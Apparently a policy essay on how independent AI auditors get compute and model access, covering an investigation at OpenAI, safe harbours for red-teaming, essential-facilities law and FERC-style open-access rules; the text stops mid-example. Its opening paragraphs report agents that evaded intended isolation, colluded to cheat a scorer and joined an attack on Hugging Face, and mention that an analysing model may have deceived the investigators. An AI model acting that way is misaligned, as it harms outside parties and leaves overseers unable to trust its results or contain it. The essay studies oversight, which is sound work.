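The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach relied on a large amount of donated compute. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, an estimated 30–40% of which are impossible to complete as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. These agents worked together to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

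Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed with the company, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested one of the questions, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement ruled out any judgement on OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

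The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100.

Goyal and colleagues cite these restrictions as a sign that auditors have little authority. They also note that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. They call this the sole external investigation, although OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its main findings.

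The investigators were more positive. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the main message board. They also wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text.

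Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, 400 times the $1,000 grant. The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. OpenAI also raised their rate limits on the second and third visits. They used Sol to read the transcripts and write well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than they could check. They warned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

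With their own chips, the auditors might have been able to check the analysis using an open-weight model, if OpenAI had agreed to let them run one on the transcripts. An auditor that can only afford to analyse evidence with the developer's own model has to trust the company it is investigating a little more than it should.

### Does free compute compromise an evaluator?

Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is good evidence that the prospect of future access can affect a report even when the evaluators accept no cash.

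Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, cannot deal with this pressure. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly for fear of not being invited back, and says that no question in the standard's checklist would detect this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further, arguing that METR cannot be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away for writing a critical report.

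One could reply that an evaluator without compute would find out even less. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI assistance. An investigation with a known bias is still more useful than none, because readers can allow for the bias.

This is a good argument for accepting compute, but a weaker one for accepting it from the company under investigation, since a foundation could have paid the $400,000 instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. If such a fund bought tokens at the normal price, a developer could no longer punish a critic by cancelling free credits.

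Even if a fund paid for evaluators' compute, a developer could still refuse to share its transcripts or unreleased models, which the fund could not buy elsewhere. For an investigation like the one at OpenAI, dependence on access therefore threatens independence more than dependence on free compute does. Evaluators who mostly test models already on sale are in a better position, because a fund could pay for both their compute and their access.

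### Safe harbours

A developer can also suspend the account of a researcher who pays for every query. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked companies to make two promises to people who test released models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect them from lawsuits, including claims under American laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect them from losing their accounts.

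Longpre and colleagues argue that the threat of suspension alone can deter researchers from testing a model, because they often need the same account for other work. Someone who has spent a year studying Claude may not want to risk that project for one test that breaks Anthropic's rules. Free credits don't remove this risk, since the $1,000 grants were subject to the standard usage policies.

Companies adopted only part of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed testers to attack its models but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of the proposal. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven major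 developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

Developers can struggle to tell researchers from attackers because both may send exactly the same queries. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could review applications in advance, or at least hear appeals after a suspension. This would use very little of a developer's compute, so a shortage of chips doesn't justify refusing it.

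## Whether compute is an essential facility in competition law

A developer or auditor that cannot rent computing power could ask a court to make a cloud provider supply it. Its chances would be poor, because even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. The main exception is the essential facilities doctrine, under which the owner of an asset that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate may have to share it. American courts have nearly abandoned the doctrine, while the EU's highest court made some refusals easier to challenge in 2025. (Regulation can also impose access without proof of an offence.)

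### The American cases

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market. To break this law, a company must have a monopoly and have gained or kept it by something other than a better product, skill or luck. Just having a monopoly or charging high prices is not enough. In a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate, the Supreme Court recognised a private company's general right to decide whom it deals with.

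The exceptions come from a handful of cases. In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), a group of railway companies had acquired the two bridges and the ferry that carried trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis. A fourth crossing was physically possible but prohibitively expensive. The government asked the Court to break up the group, but the Court instead ordered it to admit other railways on equal terms, as part-owners or paying users, and said it would break the group up if the parties failed to agree. Maurer and Scotchmer, in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, stress that the crossings were run to cover their costs and had never paid a dividend. Equal terms would have helped the other railways much less if everyone had paid a monopoly price.

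Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its right to serve a town expired, the town could set up its own power system. The company tried to prevent this by refusing to sell the towns wholesale power or to carry power they bought elsewhere. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that these refusals were illegal.

*MCI v. AT&T* (1983) produced the test that lower courts now use. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to reach people's telephones, and AT&T refused to connect it. A federal appeals court held that a claimant must prove four things:

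1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Courts disagree about how badly the competitor must need the facility. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine Under United States Antitrust Law* (Pitofsky, Patterson and Hooks, 2002) quotes two rulings with different standards. The first, a 1977 ruling about a football stadium in Washington, required only that exclusion be a "severe handicap" to newcomers and that building another stadium make no economic sense. The second, a later ruling, held that a facility is essential only if whoever controls it has the power to eliminate competition.

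*Aspen Skiing* (1985) concerned a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then demanded a larger share of the proceeds, cancelled the ticket, and refused to cooperate even when the smaller company in effect offered to buy its tickets at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because the jury could conclude that it had given up profitable sales to harm a competitor. An appeals court had called the joint ticket an essential facility, but the Supreme Court found it unnecessary to consider that doctrine.

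The most recent of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Congress had required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors. A law firm with telephone service from AT&T alleged that Verizon filled competitors' orders late, or only after its own. The Court held that this would not be monopolisation even if it were true. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had not ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and it did not sell the parts of its network at issue to the public. Regulators had also already dealt with the complaint, and Verizon had paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to its competitors. The Court declined either to adopt or to reject the essential facilities doctrine, writing, "We have never recognized such a doctrine".

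Microsoft has told investors that it meets Copilot's needs before those of Azure's customers, which resembles the allegation against Verizon. After *Trinko*, a customer would struggle to challenge this priority in an American court. But one of the Court's reasons, that regulators already oversaw Verizon's sharing, doesn't apply here, because no American regulator supervises who gets accelerators. Maurer and Scotchmer cite two legal scholars, Christina Bohannan and Herbert Hovenkamp, who say the ruling can be read narrowly, as a warning against ordering companies to share when regulators are already managing the problem well.

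### The European cases

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted access to a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that refusing access would be an abuse only if the network was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller publisher, and the larger one had no objective justification. The network was not indispensable, since the smaller publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient.

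*IMS Health* (2004) applied similar conditions to intellectual property. IMS sold data on medicine sales in Germany, divided into 1,860 areas. Drug companies had built their sales teams around these areas, and German privacy law may have ruled out a second map. IMS claimed copyright in the map when a competitor, NDC, entered the market. The Court held that a company seeking a licence must intend to offer something new for which there is potential demand, and not essentially copy what the owner already sells. (Pitofsky and colleagues' article began as a statement to the EU courts on NDC's behalf, which may help explain why they describe the American doctrine as healthier than *Trinko* did two years later.)

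In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally withheld information that competitors needed to make their server software work properly with Windows. Some competitors had survived, but the court held that a marginal presence in a few niches was not effective competition.

The Android Auto case relaxed the *Bronner* test. Android Auto is Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make it work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging stations. Google refused, citing security and the need to allocate resources sensibly, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, the authority had tried to show that the case met the *Bronner* criteria by arguing that drivers had no safe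 and convenient alternative.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that a dominant company that develops a platform for outsiders as well as for itself can abuse its position by refusing access, even if the platform is not indispensable. It is enough that the platform makes the outsider's app more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition. Google, the dominant company in the case, could justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build the necessary software template within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment where the circumstances called for it.

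The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, apply the *Bronner* conditions if a company developed an asset solely for its own use. If the company developed the asset for others to use, the Commission asks more generally whether it departed from normal competition in a way that could exclude competitors. The *Bronner* conditions also do not apply if a law, regulation or contract already limits the company's freedom to refuse access, a point the Commission takes from *Lukoil Bulgaria*, a Court of Justice ruling of December 2025. A provider that had promised capacity to outsiders by contract might therefore face the more general test, which is easier for a complainant to meet.

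The EU courts could still disagree with the Commission's interpretation. The law firm Freshfields argues that the guidelines summarize the case law selectively, concentrating on the parts that make enforcement easier.

A public cloud is clearly an asset developed for others to use. If Google turned away a cloud customer, the looser test would probably apply, whereas a request for chips it had bought only for Gemini would have to meet the *Bronner* conditions. The two cases may be hard to separate in practice, since Google uses TPUs for both and could move them from one to the other.

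Under the guidelines, a dominant company may also break the law by offering unreasonable terms or answering requests too slowly. A small developer could use this to challenge a provider that insisted on three-year contracts. The provider would have to prove any justification with evidence, and vague claims about a shortage wouldn't be enough. That would help customers, who cannot see the provider's booking records. But none of this applies unless the provider is dominant, and Crowell's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) notes that dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40%. Amazon's 26% share of cloud spending is well below that.

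### The four elements applied to chips

The *MCI* test gives different results for the three groups of users, but none of them is likely to satisfy all four elements.

| Element | Rival developer | Academic laboratory | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the chips | Unlikely, except perhaps for very large clusters | No | No |
| The user cannot duplicate them | Plausible for a start-up that needs a large cluster | Unlikely for a small cluster | Unlikely, as it can usually rent elsewhere |
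| The owner has refused a competitor | Yes, if the owner also sells models | Not normally a competitor | Not normally a competitor |
| The owner could feasibly provide them | Doubtful in a shortage | Yes, for small amounts | Yes, for small amounts |

**Control by a monopolist.** American courts usually look for a market share above 70% and almost never find monopoly power below 50%, according to John Taladay, a competition lawyer writing in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than 50% of cloud spending, but none does alone, and a claimant cannot simply add their shares. EU law recognises collective dominance, which can arise when companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. To sustain this, they must be able to detect when one of them stops coordinating and have a credible way to punish it. The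 three cloud companies compete to supply Anthropic, which suggests that they are not coordinating.

A rival developer could try to define the market more narrowly. It might need 100,000 accelerators on one network within three months, and only one company might have them. This is the best argument for treating chips as an essential facility, but the company's advantage could disappear when a competitor opens its next data centre. Auditors and academics can't use the argument, because many companies can supply the 64 accelerators they might need.

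**Duplication.** Anthropic's leases on its own data centres suggest that the largest developers can reduce their dependence on the cloud over time. The European Commission considers how long an asset would take to duplicate, which matters in an industry where a developer can fall a generation behind in a year. A start-up has a better claim than Anthropic because it could not finance a data centre. A university may be able to buy a few dozen accelerators and use them for years. An auditor that needs chips for two weeks would waste money buying them, but it can rent them from a specialist such as CoreWeave or Lambda. American courts do not treat a facility as essential if equivalent ones exist, even if using them costs somewhat more.

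The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* describes the lower courts' essential facilities doctrine as one for "a vertically integrated monopolist", which controls an input and also operates in a related market. An auditor of language models, unlike a developer, doesn't compete with Google in such a market. If Google refused chips to an auditor to avoid embarrassment, it would be protecting Gemini's reputation without removing a competitor.

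Some evaluators sell products. If a cloud provider sold monitoring software like Apollo Research's and cut off Apollo's access to computing power, Apollo could claim to be a competitor in that market. In the Android Auto case, the Italian authority relied partly on the possibility that Google would develop an app like Enel's, so an evaluator in Europe might be able to make this claim before the provider had a product on sale. METR, as a non-profit, would find this argument harder to make.

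The public would have trouble suing on an auditor's behalf. In *Trinko*, three justices would have dismissed the case without deciding whether Verizon had broken the law, because the law firm that sued was harmed only through the harm to AT&T. Someone injured by a model that an auditor never got to test would be even further removed from the cloud company's refusal to provide compute.

The 1977 stadium ruling said that an owner need not share a facility if sharing would be impractical or would stop it from serving its own customers adequately. A railway bridge can carry an extra train between scheduled ones, but an accelerator running one customer's job has little or no room for another's. If every chip is busy, a court can help a rival developer only by taking chips from somebody else. A large provider could easily find 64 accelerators for an auditor, however. The users who could most easily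 meet the fourth element, feasibility, therefore mostly fail the third, which requires that the owner denied the facility to a competitor.

### Setting a price and a quantity

Even if a claimant proved all four elements, the court would still have to decide what the provider must supply and at what price. The Supreme Court objected in *Trinko* that orders to share make judges "act as central planners", a job they are badly suited to.

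A judge who ordered a provider to sell computing power to a rival would have to set the price, which would be hard because chip prices vary so much. Suppose the rival developer offers $2.50 per accelerator-hour and the provider asks for $5.27, roughly what SpaceX charged Anthropic in June 2026. For 100,000 accelerators, the difference is about $2.4 billion a year. The right price would depend on the type of chip, the network, the length of the contract and how scarce chips were that month. The judge would also have to decide whether the rival should get 100,000 accelerators or 50,000, and whether it was entitled to newer chips as they came out.

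The same difference in price comes to about $60,000 for 64 accelerators over two weeks. A court could remove most of the difficulty by ordering the provider to charge an auditor what it charges other small customers.

Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, argues that critics exaggerate how hard it is to administer orders to share an essential facility. In *Terminal Railroad*, the Court told the companies to negotiate fair terms and used the threat of a break-up to make them agree, rather than setting a price itself. This approach might work in a dispute between Google and a large developer, but the threat would be much less credible in a dispute over an auditor's chips, because no judge would break up Google's cloud business over two weeks of computing.

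*Terminal Railroad* would be a closer precedent if the providers acted together. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft set up a shared cluster for safety research and let each company veto its critics, a court could order them to admit qualified researchers on equal terms. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court distinguished joint action from a refusal by a single company partly because courts can remedy joint action this way without estimating a market price.

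### Queries to a closed model

An auditor who wants to test Claude cannot use Gemini instead. Several clouds sell access to Claude, but Anthropic controls the model, and nobody else can reproduce it from its published descriptions. Query access therefore meets the second element of the *MCI* test far better than chips do. It also meets the fourth, because the developer already sells it to the public, and serving one more customer takes some computing power but no new kind of service.

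The first element is harder to prove. To decide whether a company has a monopoly, courts usually ask whether buyers could switch to something similar, and a business that dislikes Claude can buy GPT or Gemini. *Eastman Kodak* (1992) is a partial exception. Kodak refused to sell copier parts to independent repair companies, which had no other source. Because owners of Kodak copiers could not use another maker's parts, a market could exist for the parts of a single brand. *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer* (Nachbar, 2023) discusses the case as one that the essential facilities doctrine could have covered.

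An auditor is in a similar position to those repair companies. The large difference is that the repair companies were taking business from Kodak, which also repaired copiers, while Anthropic tests Claude and publishes results but doesn't sell audits. If developers began selling customers safety certificates, an independent auditor would have a much better claim.

*IMS Health* offers auditors some help in Europe if the developer claims intellectual property rights in its model. An independent audit is a new service that the developer cannot provide for its own model. A rival that wanted to query Claude to train a near-copy would have a weaker case. But the auditor would still have to show that the developer was dominant and that refusing access harmed competition.

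The kind of access also matters, because *Trinko* distinguished between a product that the owner already sells, like a ski ticket, and parts of its system that it has never offered to anyone. Ordinary queries to a released model are like the ski ticket, while activations, gradients and versions without safety training are closer to the internal parts of Verizon's network, because the developer might have to build new systems to provide them safely. EU law would probably draw a similar line. The looser test could apply to a public API, because the developer builds it for outsiders, but the developer would probably have to share internals or an unreleased model only if the *Bronner* conditions were met.

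The law therefore fits best after a model has gone on sale, but evaluators most need help before the launch or when they want to examine the model's internals. In those cases, a developer also has its strongest grounds for refusing.

A developer would also have a plausible security defence, particularly if access could expose the weights. The European Commission accepts security as a justification only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. An auditor could reply that running its tests on the developer's own machines would be safe enough. The guidelines protect existing customers from being cut off only if they compete with the supplier, follow regular commercial practice and place ordinary orders. A developer that closed an auditor's account for trying to bypass its safeguards might argue that such testing was not an ordinary order.

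### Whether courts should revive the doctrine

Guggenberger wants courts to apply the essential facilities doctrine to digital gatekeepers, and rejects the Chicago School argument that excluding rivals is unprofitable. He also notes that reports from both Democrats and Republicans in Congress endorsed rights of access in 2020. He discloses work for clients whose interests conflict with those of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. His argument is strongest when the gatekeeper has no close substitute. It does little to help a rival developer while Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and specialist cloud companies all rent out accelerators.

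Maurer and Scotchmer defend a narrower doctrine. They think its original purpose was to preserve the savings that come from sharing. Separate railway crossings at St. Louis would have wasted money, but joint control by a few companies let them exclude the rest. Sharing on equal terms kept the savings and opened the crossings to all the companies.

Evaluators need less hardware if they share it. If 26 evaluators each need 64 accelerators for two weeks a year, they can take turns on one cluster of 64. If each bought its own, they would need 1,664 accelerators, all idle for 50 weeks a year. But ordinary cloud rental already provides this saving, so evaluators would need a court order to get it only if providers refused to rent for short periods.

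A closed model fits Maurer and Scotchmer's account better. Training a second copy of a frontier model just to audit it would be very wasteful, while letting an auditor query the existing one costs little. However, their account concerns assets that customers or competitors share, and it would have to be stretched to include an auditor whose main public benefit is safety.

Nachbar thinks the doctrine is "too useful to be useful". A company breaks Section 2 only if it has market power and engages in anticompetitive conduct, but the *MCI* elements do not cover its reason for refusing access. A court applying them might therefore treat a refusal caused by a shortage like one meant to protect the provider's own model. The later ruling that lets owners raise legitimate business reasons under the fourth element would help. Nachbar argues that ordinary monopolisation law is enough if the claimant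 can prove an anticompetitive motive. He would keep compulsory access as a remedy against companies that have already broken the law.

This objection is persuasive for chips, because shortages give providers many innocent reasons to refuse. It also suggests that a rival developer should look for evidence that rules those reasons out. Suppose SpaceX cancelled its contract with Anthropic, refused an offer at the full market price and left the machines idle. That would look much more like *Aspen Skiing* than *Trinko*, and Anthropic could argue that the refusal was unlawful without claiming that the chips were essential. Anthropic would have a far weaker case if SpaceX used the machines to train Grok.

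The same approach wouldn't help an auditor. A provider that dropped a profitable customer after a critical report might be acting out of malice, but competition law doesn't cover malice towards a critic that doesn't compete with the provider.

Erik Hovenkamp, writing alongside Taladay, suggests that courts should treat a platform's refusal to deal more like tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to win sales of another. This approach would suit a complaint that a cloud provider was using its chips to promote its own model. The complainant would still have to show that the provider has power in the cloud market, and most claims about chips fail on that point.

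### Whether forced sharing discourages investment

Companies may build less if they expect courts to make them share what they build. An illustrative data centre costs $10 billion. Demand is equally likely to be strong, in which case the site earns $24 billion, or to collapse, in which case it earns nothing.

50% × $24 billion − $10 billion = $2 billion expected profit

People will ask courts for access only to data centres that are in demand, so orders to share would apply only to successful ones. If the owner of a successful site had to rent out part of it cheaply, and this reduced its earnings to $18 billion, the project would lose $1 billion on average. The owner probably wouldn't build it, and the shortage of computing power would get worse.

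The Supreme Court added in *Trinko* that competitors, too, may invest less if they can rely on someone else's facility. Anthropic might not have leased its own data centres or made its software work on several kinds of chip if a court had guaranteed it access to Google's data centres.

The damage depends largely on the price. In the example, an order to rent at the full market price would leave the owner with its $24 billion and its incentive to build. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the Android Auto case, allowing Google an "appropriate benefit" as well as payment for the cost of development. It also said that the need to protect investment doesn't justify applying the *Bronner* test when a company has built a platform for outsiders. However, a market price would do little for a start-up or university that could not afford the chips.

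The objection that mandatory access discourages investment has little force when an order grants auditors only a small amount of computing power. No company would cancel a data centre because it might have to rent out 64 accelerators at the normal price for two weeks, and an auditor given access would not abandon plans to build its own. When the model is closed, its developer has more to fear from what an audit reveals than from the cost of providing the computing power. Exposing faults could even encourage investment in safer models.

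Project DISCO's *Essential Facilities in Tech*, on a technology-industry policy blog, warns that rights of access could also discourage companies from opening their platforms to outsiders. The European rule does create some incentive to stay closed, because *Bronner* protects a dominant company that keeps an asset to itself, while one that opens it may lose that protection. Cloud providers are unlikely to give up their rental income to keep that protection. But a developer considering its first white-box pilot earns nothing comparable from it, and lawyers who thought the developer might be dominant could reasonably advise against giving one auditor access that others might then demand.

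## Open-access and equal-treatment rules

A regulator can set the terms of access in advance, whereas a court hears a complaint only after a company has refused someone, who must then prove an offence. The United States set such terms in 1996 for electricity lines and local telephone networks. In both industries, the owner of the network also competed with companies that needed it, as an integrated cloud provider does.

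### Equal treatment and separation

An equal-treatment rule requires the owner to give outsiders the same prices, queue and information as its own business. A weaker rule would only require the owner to treat all outside customers alike. Microsoft could obey the weaker rule and still give Copilot priority over every Azure customer.

Functional separation goes further by requiring a company that keeps both businesses to run them separately, with different staff and limits on the information they share. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, did this in 2006 by putting its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to serve BT's competitors and its own retail business alike.

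Structural separation puts the cloud business and the model-building business under different owners. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government lawsuit and kept its long-distance business.

For Google, equal treatment would mean that the Gemini team joined the same queue for TPUs as Google Cloud's customers. Functional separation would also stop the people who allocate TPUs from telling the Gemini team what a competitor had ordered. Structural separation would force Google to sell either its cloud business or its AI laboratory. Only a sale would remove the motive to favour Gemini, so under the other two rules somebody would have to keep checking that Google complied.

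### Electricity lines and Order 888

In the early 1990s, most large American utilities both generated electricity and owned the high-voltage lines that carried it. An independent power producer could sell to a distant town only if the utilities in between agreed to carry its power, and those utilities often wanted to sell the town their own.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees electricity transmission between states and must by law correct undue discrimination. FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), known as Order 888, required every utility under its authority that owned, controlled or operated interstate lines to file a tariff, a public document setting out its prices and terms. FERC wrote a model tariff with minimum conditions. Of about 166 such utilities, 106 had already filed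 some form of open-access tariff, but FERC wanted a single standard.

The utility also had to use its own tariff when it carried power for its new wholesale sales and purchases. It got the same terms as its competitors, so bad terms would hurt its own traders too.

A published price is of little use if the utility can say that the line is full. FERC concluded that it could not end discrimination without equal access to information. Its companion rule, *Open Access Same-Time Information System* (1996), or Order 889, required each utility to create or join an online system, known as OASIS. The system let outsiders see how much capacity was available at the same time as the utility's own traders. The rule also required utilities to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power.

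FERC did not make any utility sell its lines or power stations. It also left existing supply contracts in place, though either side could ask to change certain contracts case by case. FERC expected the rules to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

Some details of these rules are relevant to compute. A utility could reserve capacity for expected growth in its own customers' demand, but it had to offer that capacity to others until those customers needed it. If short-term capacity ran out, a request for a longer period could displace a request for a shorter one. If a customer wanted firm service that the lines could not provide, the utility had to expand them, provided the customer paid.

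### Why FERC strengthened the rules

By 1999 FERC had concluded that separating staff was not enough. In Order 2000 it encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators while keeping ownership. Many utilities did, but others, especially in the South-East and much of the West, kept running their own lines.

FERC revisited the tariff in 2005. According to FERC, its request for comments drew more than 4,000 pages of replies, and it issued Order 890 in February 2007.

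The main weakness was the discretion Order 888 had left to utilities. They had to post their available capacity, but FERC had not settled how to calculate it. The calculation allows for breakdowns, growth in demand and power that takes unexpected routes through the grid. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts and the utility has sold 600. If it holds back 100 for emergencies and growth, it posts 300 as available. If it holds back 350, it posts 50. An engineer could defend either figure, and a competitor would struggle to show that the utility had chosen the lower one to keep it out.

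In Order 890, FERC called for consistent calculation methods and made utilities disclose more of their assumptions. It also opened up the planning of new lines, because a utility has little reason to build a line that would mainly bring in competitors' power. FERC relied heavily on the argument that utilities still had the motive and the opportunity to discriminate, so the order is better evidence that utilities could evade the first set of rules than of how often they did.

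The rules on which employees could talk to each other also needed rewriting, and the specialist regulator was still revising them after twelve years. In 2006, an appeals court struck down part of a later version as it applied to gas pipelines. FERC (2008) then proposed to narrow the rules to the areas where companies were most likely to favour their affiliates, and to "make compliance less elusive".

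### Telephone networks

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made established local telephone companies lease competitors parts of their networks, including the wires into people's homes and the switches that connected calls. This is called unbundling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, told states to base the rent on what an efficient modern network would cost, which was often less than the companies had spent on their own networks.

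Competitors' share of American telephone lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 18% at the end of 2004, according to the FCC. But many of the new companies leased a complete service and built little themselves, so much of this competition lasted only as long as the rule that required leasing. After an appeals court overturned key rules in 2004, the FCC phased out the duty to lease switches for ordinary customers. AT&T, which had come to depend on leased lines to sell local calls, stopped seeking new household customers that year.

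Most of the evidence, at least in Europe, suggests that unbundling discourages investment. The economists Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012) studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years and found that stricter access rules reduced investment, both by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. They also found that regulators tended to tighten access rules after established companies had invested more. A company that expects this has a reason to invest less.

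Unbundling can still benefit customers. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) found that in Britain it did little to increase the number of broadband subscribers after the early years, but that the companies that used it offered faster connections.

The damage to investment could be greater for compute than for telephones. Copper wires last for decades, so a telephone network remains useful for years even if its owner stops expanding it. A cloud provider has to replace its accelerators every few years to keep up, and a rule that discouraged it from buying the next generation would soon make the shortage worse.

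### Applying Order 888 to accelerators

An equivalent of Order 888 would change most at Microsoft, where Amy Hood has said Azure gets what is left after Copilot and research. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 new accelerators. It wants 6,000 for its own products and 2,000 for its researchers, and its cloud customers request 8,000. If the provider serves itself first, the customers get 2,000, a quarter of what they requested. If it divides the accelerators in proportion to requests, the customers get 5,000. An evaluator that requested 64 would get 40 instead of 16.

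The provider's own products would get 3,750 chips instead of 6,000. Copilot's users would get slower or worse service as a result, and a regulator would have to explain why Azure's customers deserved the chips more. Both sides would also have reason to exaggerate their requests.

**The provider's own tariff.** Making Google rent TPUs to the Gemini team at the published price would accomplish little by itself. At any price, the Gemini team's payments would stay inside Google, while Anthropic's would go to another company. FERC could limit this problem because it also supervised the prices that utilities charged for transmission, but no regulator supervises what Google charges for TPUs.

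A megawatt is the same product whoever delivers it, but an hour on an Nvidia H100 differs from an hour on a TPU or a Trainium chip. Networking matters too, because 1,000 chips on one fast network can do work that 1,000 scattered chips cannot. A standard tariff for computing power would need separate terms for each chip, cluster size and type of network, and would need revising with every new generation of chips.

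FERC was able to leave most existing contracts alone because power lines outlast them, but chips often don't outlast their contracts. Many of Microsoft's new GPUs are under contract for most of their useful lives, so they would be nearly obsolete by the time an open-access rule applied to them. Cancelling the contracts would take compute from OpenAI and other customers that had planned around it, and would make new data centres harder to finance.

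Microsoft built its 2020 supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. An open-access rule that divided such a machine among outsiders could stop the training run it was built for. But if the law exempted dedicated clusters, a provider could design each new site around its own model and claim the exemption for all of it. Regulators could limit the exemption to clusters whose customer had signed before construction began, although a provider could have its own laboratory sign by then.

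The dispute over spare transmission capacity would probably recur with computing power, in a worse form. A cloud provider could say that its idle chips were spares, reserved or needed for a coming launch, and it would sometimes be right. FERC's rule for capacity that a utility was saving for later would help, because the provider could keep its claim on the chips but would have to rent them out until it needed them. This would suit an evaluator whose tests can stop and restart much better than a developer in the middle of a large training run.

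A public list of available accelerators would let an evaluator check a provider's claim that it had none. It would also let Amazon, Google and Microsoft watch each other's prices and spare capacity, which could make it easier to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Providers could instead file detailed records with a regulator and publish only whether they could fill small orders. An evaluator could then find out whether it can have 64 chips next month without Google disclosing the size of its largest cluster.

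Using separate staff to keep a customer's plans from the provider's model developers would directly address Anthropic's worry that suppliers may use what they learn to compete with it, and would cost the provider fairly little. Separating the decisions about chips is harder. Satya Nadella's remarks to investors suggest that at Microsoft those decisions reach top executives who are responsible for both cloud customers and model development.

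Evaluators could miss out even if all of this worked. FERC's model tariff favoured longer requests over shorter ones when capacity ran out, which would put a two-week audit behind a two-year contract. The duty to expand would not help an evaluator who could not pay for a new data centre, or a provider still waiting for Nvidia to deliver. A simpler rule would do more for this group: each provider would have to publish a standard offer for small, short rentals and fill those orders in turn. That would avoid the hard questions about large clusters, and it would be easy to check. (Keeping back a fixed share for named users is a different remedy.)

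### Cost plus opportunity cost

Equal-treatment rules still require a way to set the price. One well-known method, which economists associate with Robert Willig and William Baumol, is to charge the direct cost of supply plus the opportunity cost, which is the profit the owner would have made from the best alternative use of the capacity.

In a hypothetical case, an accelerator costs the provider $2.00 an hour, including each hour's share of the purchase price. Another customer would have paid $3.50 an hour, so the provider gives up $1.50 an hour in profit if it serves an evaluator instead.

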